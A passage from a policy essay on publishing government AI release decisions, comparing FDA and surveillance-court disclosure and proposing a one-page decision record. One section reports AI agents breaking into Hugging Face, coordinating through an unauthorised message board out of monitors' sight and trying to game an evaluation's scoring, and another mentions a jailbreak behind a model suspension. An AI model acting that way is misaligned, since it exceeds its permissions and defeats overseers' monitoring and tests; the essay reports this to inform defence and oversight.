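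The death rate among people who had the operation fell, so readers of the report cards would have thought care was improving. One real improvement was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues cautioned that they had measured only short-run effects and that the long-run benefits might be large.

A badly chosen statistic could do similar damage in AI oversight. Suppose the government published how many early users of each restricted model later suffered a security breach. A developer could improve its figure by choosing large banks with strong defenses and refusing small rural hospitals, even though the hospitals may need the model most.

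Across these studies, disclosure worked best when readers could quickly understand the information and act on it. A Ugandan head teacher could compare the payment in the newspaper with the money that arrived, and a diner could go to another restaurant. Few people could act on a table of raw benchmark scores for an AI model. Readers could use a plain statement of what officials decided and why, if specialists could check it against the evidence and the people affected had somewhere to complain.

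### How the drug regulator and the surveillance court publish

Two American institutions already publish parts of files that contain trade secrets or intelligence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, and usually hears only from the government.

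| | What the public gets | When | What officials remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approvals | Staff reviews, a summary of the reasons and any disagreements | Within 30 days of approval, for drugs with a new active ingredient | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| FDA rejections | The letter explaining what was wrong with the application | Since 2025, soon after the FDA sends it, under the agency's stated policy | The same, plus personal information |
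| Surveillance court | Opinions that interpret the law in a significant way | After a declassification review, which has a limit of 180 days | Classified details, such as targets and methods |

Federal law requires the summary in an FDA approval file to describe disagreements within the review team and explain how officials resolved them. Staff who took part in the decision are named in the file only if they consent to being named. Reviewers of AI models could have the same choice, which would ease the worry that junior staff will not criticise a popular test in writing.

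For decades the FDA kept its rejection letters private and left companies to describe them. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and reported in the BMJ, a medical journal, that the releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the companies that received them told the public. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters. It added 89 in September and promised to release new ones promptly. AI developers could likewise leave unflattering test results out of their system cards.

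The surveillance court is a closer match for decisions based on intelligence. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the director of national intelligence must review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. If an opinion has to stay secret, the attorney general must publish an unclassified summary of how the court interpreted the law. The public can therefore learn what surveillance the government believes is legal without learning who the targets are. In May 2017, for example, the government released an opinion in which the court criticised the NSA for a "lack of candor" about improper searches of Americans' communications.

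In June 2026, the Commerce Department could similarly have explained why it thought using a model over the internet counted as an export, while redacting any intelligence about who had obtained Claude Mythos 5. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the director of national intelligence, so his office already has experience with this kind of redaction.

Neither the FDA nor the surveillance court is a complete model for AI oversight. The FDA has legal power to keep a drug off the market, so companies can't avoid disclosure by skipping its review, as they could if the review were voluntary. Independent judges write the surveillance court's opinions, whereas an AI restriction may be written entirely by the agency that imposes it. Intelligence officials also have a large say in what to remove from the court's opinions, including passages that embarrass them.

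### Public reports on the Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy cited both publications in its lawsuit as evidence that detailed disclosure about AI safety can be quick.

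METR and Redwood used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They found that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and announced tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments and better monitoring.

Other developers could use this information immediately. A company that runs hundreds of agents at once could check whether they have any shared place to leave messages, even if each is supposed to work alone. It could also look for unusual coordination across all its agents, which a monitor that reads one transcript at a time might miss. METR judged that the agents had been trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Evaluators therefore need to protect the scoring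 system as well as the answer key.

Government testers could test for this kind of failure, and perhaps they already do. As Protect Democracy complained, outside researchers can't find out whether the unpublished review framework includes such tests, so they may duplicate the government's work or miss something that officials assume others are covering.

The reports had limits as a model for disclosure. OpenAI chose the outside investigators and controlled the records they needed. It also had less to gain than usual from silence, because Hugging Face knew about the break-in too. But publishing two accounts together let readers compare the company's version with somebody else's, which they can't do with a system card alone.

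### A one-page record of a release decision

A FOIA lawsuit can't produce criteria for restoring Fable 5 if officials never wrote any down. In *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, Kwoka and Dupey contrast open-records laws with rules that make companies publish particular facts in a set format, such as warnings on consumer products. They argue that similar rules could improve government officials' conduct, though they acknowledge that many studies of company disclosure find little effect, or costs well above the benefits.

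A record of this kind for AI release decisions could fit on one page. The table shows what officials would write in each field and how much of that information is publicly known for the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Field | What officials would write | What is public about Fable 5 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, developer and release date | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, 9 June 2026 | Nothing important |
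| Authority | The agency and the exact law | BIS, using export controls | The provision it relied on, and why remote use is an export |
| Test categories | The dangers tested and who tested for them | BIS's head said the order followed an evaluation; Anthropic said the concern was a jailbreak | Which tests officials ran, and the results |
| Outcome | The decision and its dates | Ban on foreign nationals from 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone; lifted 30 June | The full text of the directive |
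| Conditions | What the developer must do | Anthropic added a classifier and promised testers earlier access | Whether officials required either |
| Access criteria | Who may use the model, and why | No foreign nationals | The standard for letting them back in |
| Waivers | Each exception and the reason, or "none" | None announced; the permission of 26 June covered only Mythos 5 | Whether officials granted any privately |
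| Date of review | When officials must reconsider | No date announced | Whether the directive set one |

Only the model field is complete. Officials could have filled in most of the others on 12 June without describing the jailbreak. Where they needed more time, they could have written "withheld until the developer fixes the flaw", so that readers would know the omission was deliberate.

Customers would mainly use the outcome and the date of review. A review date of, say, 30 June would have helped Legion LegalTech decide whether to wait or move to another model when it lost Fable 5 in the middle of a project. The date would also stop a restriction from continuing just because nobody had acted to end it.

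Lawyers and members of Congress would examine the department's legal authority. Even without the test results, a company that disagreed with the department's reading of export law could begin to challenge it directly, and a congressional committee could begin to decide whether the law needed changing.

Other developers would benefit most from seeing the test categories and conditions. If the record for Fable 5 had shown that officials wanted a specific type of jailbreak blocked, OpenAI's engineers could have tested GPT-5.6 for it before anyone asked. Independent researchers could have run the same kind of test on Fable 5 after it returned.

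A hospital that wanted early access to a restricted model could read the published criteria and either meet them or point to a similar hospital that had been given access without meeting them. Rivals would check the waivers as closely as Ugandan head teachers checked for their missing money.

Journalists could compare many records at once and report, for example, that officials took three times as long to clear models from small companies as from large ones. Their role would be similar to that of radio stations in Brazil. But they could also turn the records into a ranking, and an agency that feared being called slow or lenient might start choosing easy cases, as the surgeons did.

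### Costs of a duty to publish

Publication can make people slower to act. Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania introduced their report cards, heart attack patients became less likely to receive a bypass, an artery-widening procedure or a diagnostic heart scan within a day of reaching hospital. Officials who know that the public will read their reasons may likewise order another test or wait for another lawyer's advice. If a model is dangerous, that delay could do more harm than secrecy would. The law could avoid much of the delay by letting officials act first and publish a basic record two days later.

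The paperwork should be manageable. If officials make 25 release decisions a year and need 40 hours to write, check and redact each record, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. A bigger worry is that cautious lawyers could fill every field with phrases such as "national security concerns", which would satisfy the law without informing readers. Set categories would help, because an official who has to tick "cyber", "biological" or "loss of control" would reveal at least the type of risk. An independent inspector could also compare some of the records with the secret files and publish how often they matched.

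A developer might stop submitting models to a voluntary review if every review produced a public record. UK AISI's experience suggests that the largest companies would accept some publicity, but they have not had every condition and waiver made public. Congress could prevent developers from opting out by making review compulsory. If review stays voluntary, officials may have to offer companies a chance to correct errors and a short delay before publication.

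The hardest problem is that officials could avoid publication by no longer making formal decisions. A duty to publish only written orders would have covered the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic but not the private request to OpenAI. It would give officials a reason to make the next request by phone. Audits in Indonesia prompted a similar kind of evasion, leading some village officials to hire more relatives.

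The duty could instead apply whenever a company delays, limits or changes a release because the government asked it to, whether by letter, in a meeting or on a call. The company would file a short note of the request, which an inspector could compare with the government's account. Some companies would still keep quiet to stay on good terms with the White House. But an official who wanted to hide a request would have to trust everyone at the company who knew about it to stay silent, including employees who might later leave for a rival.
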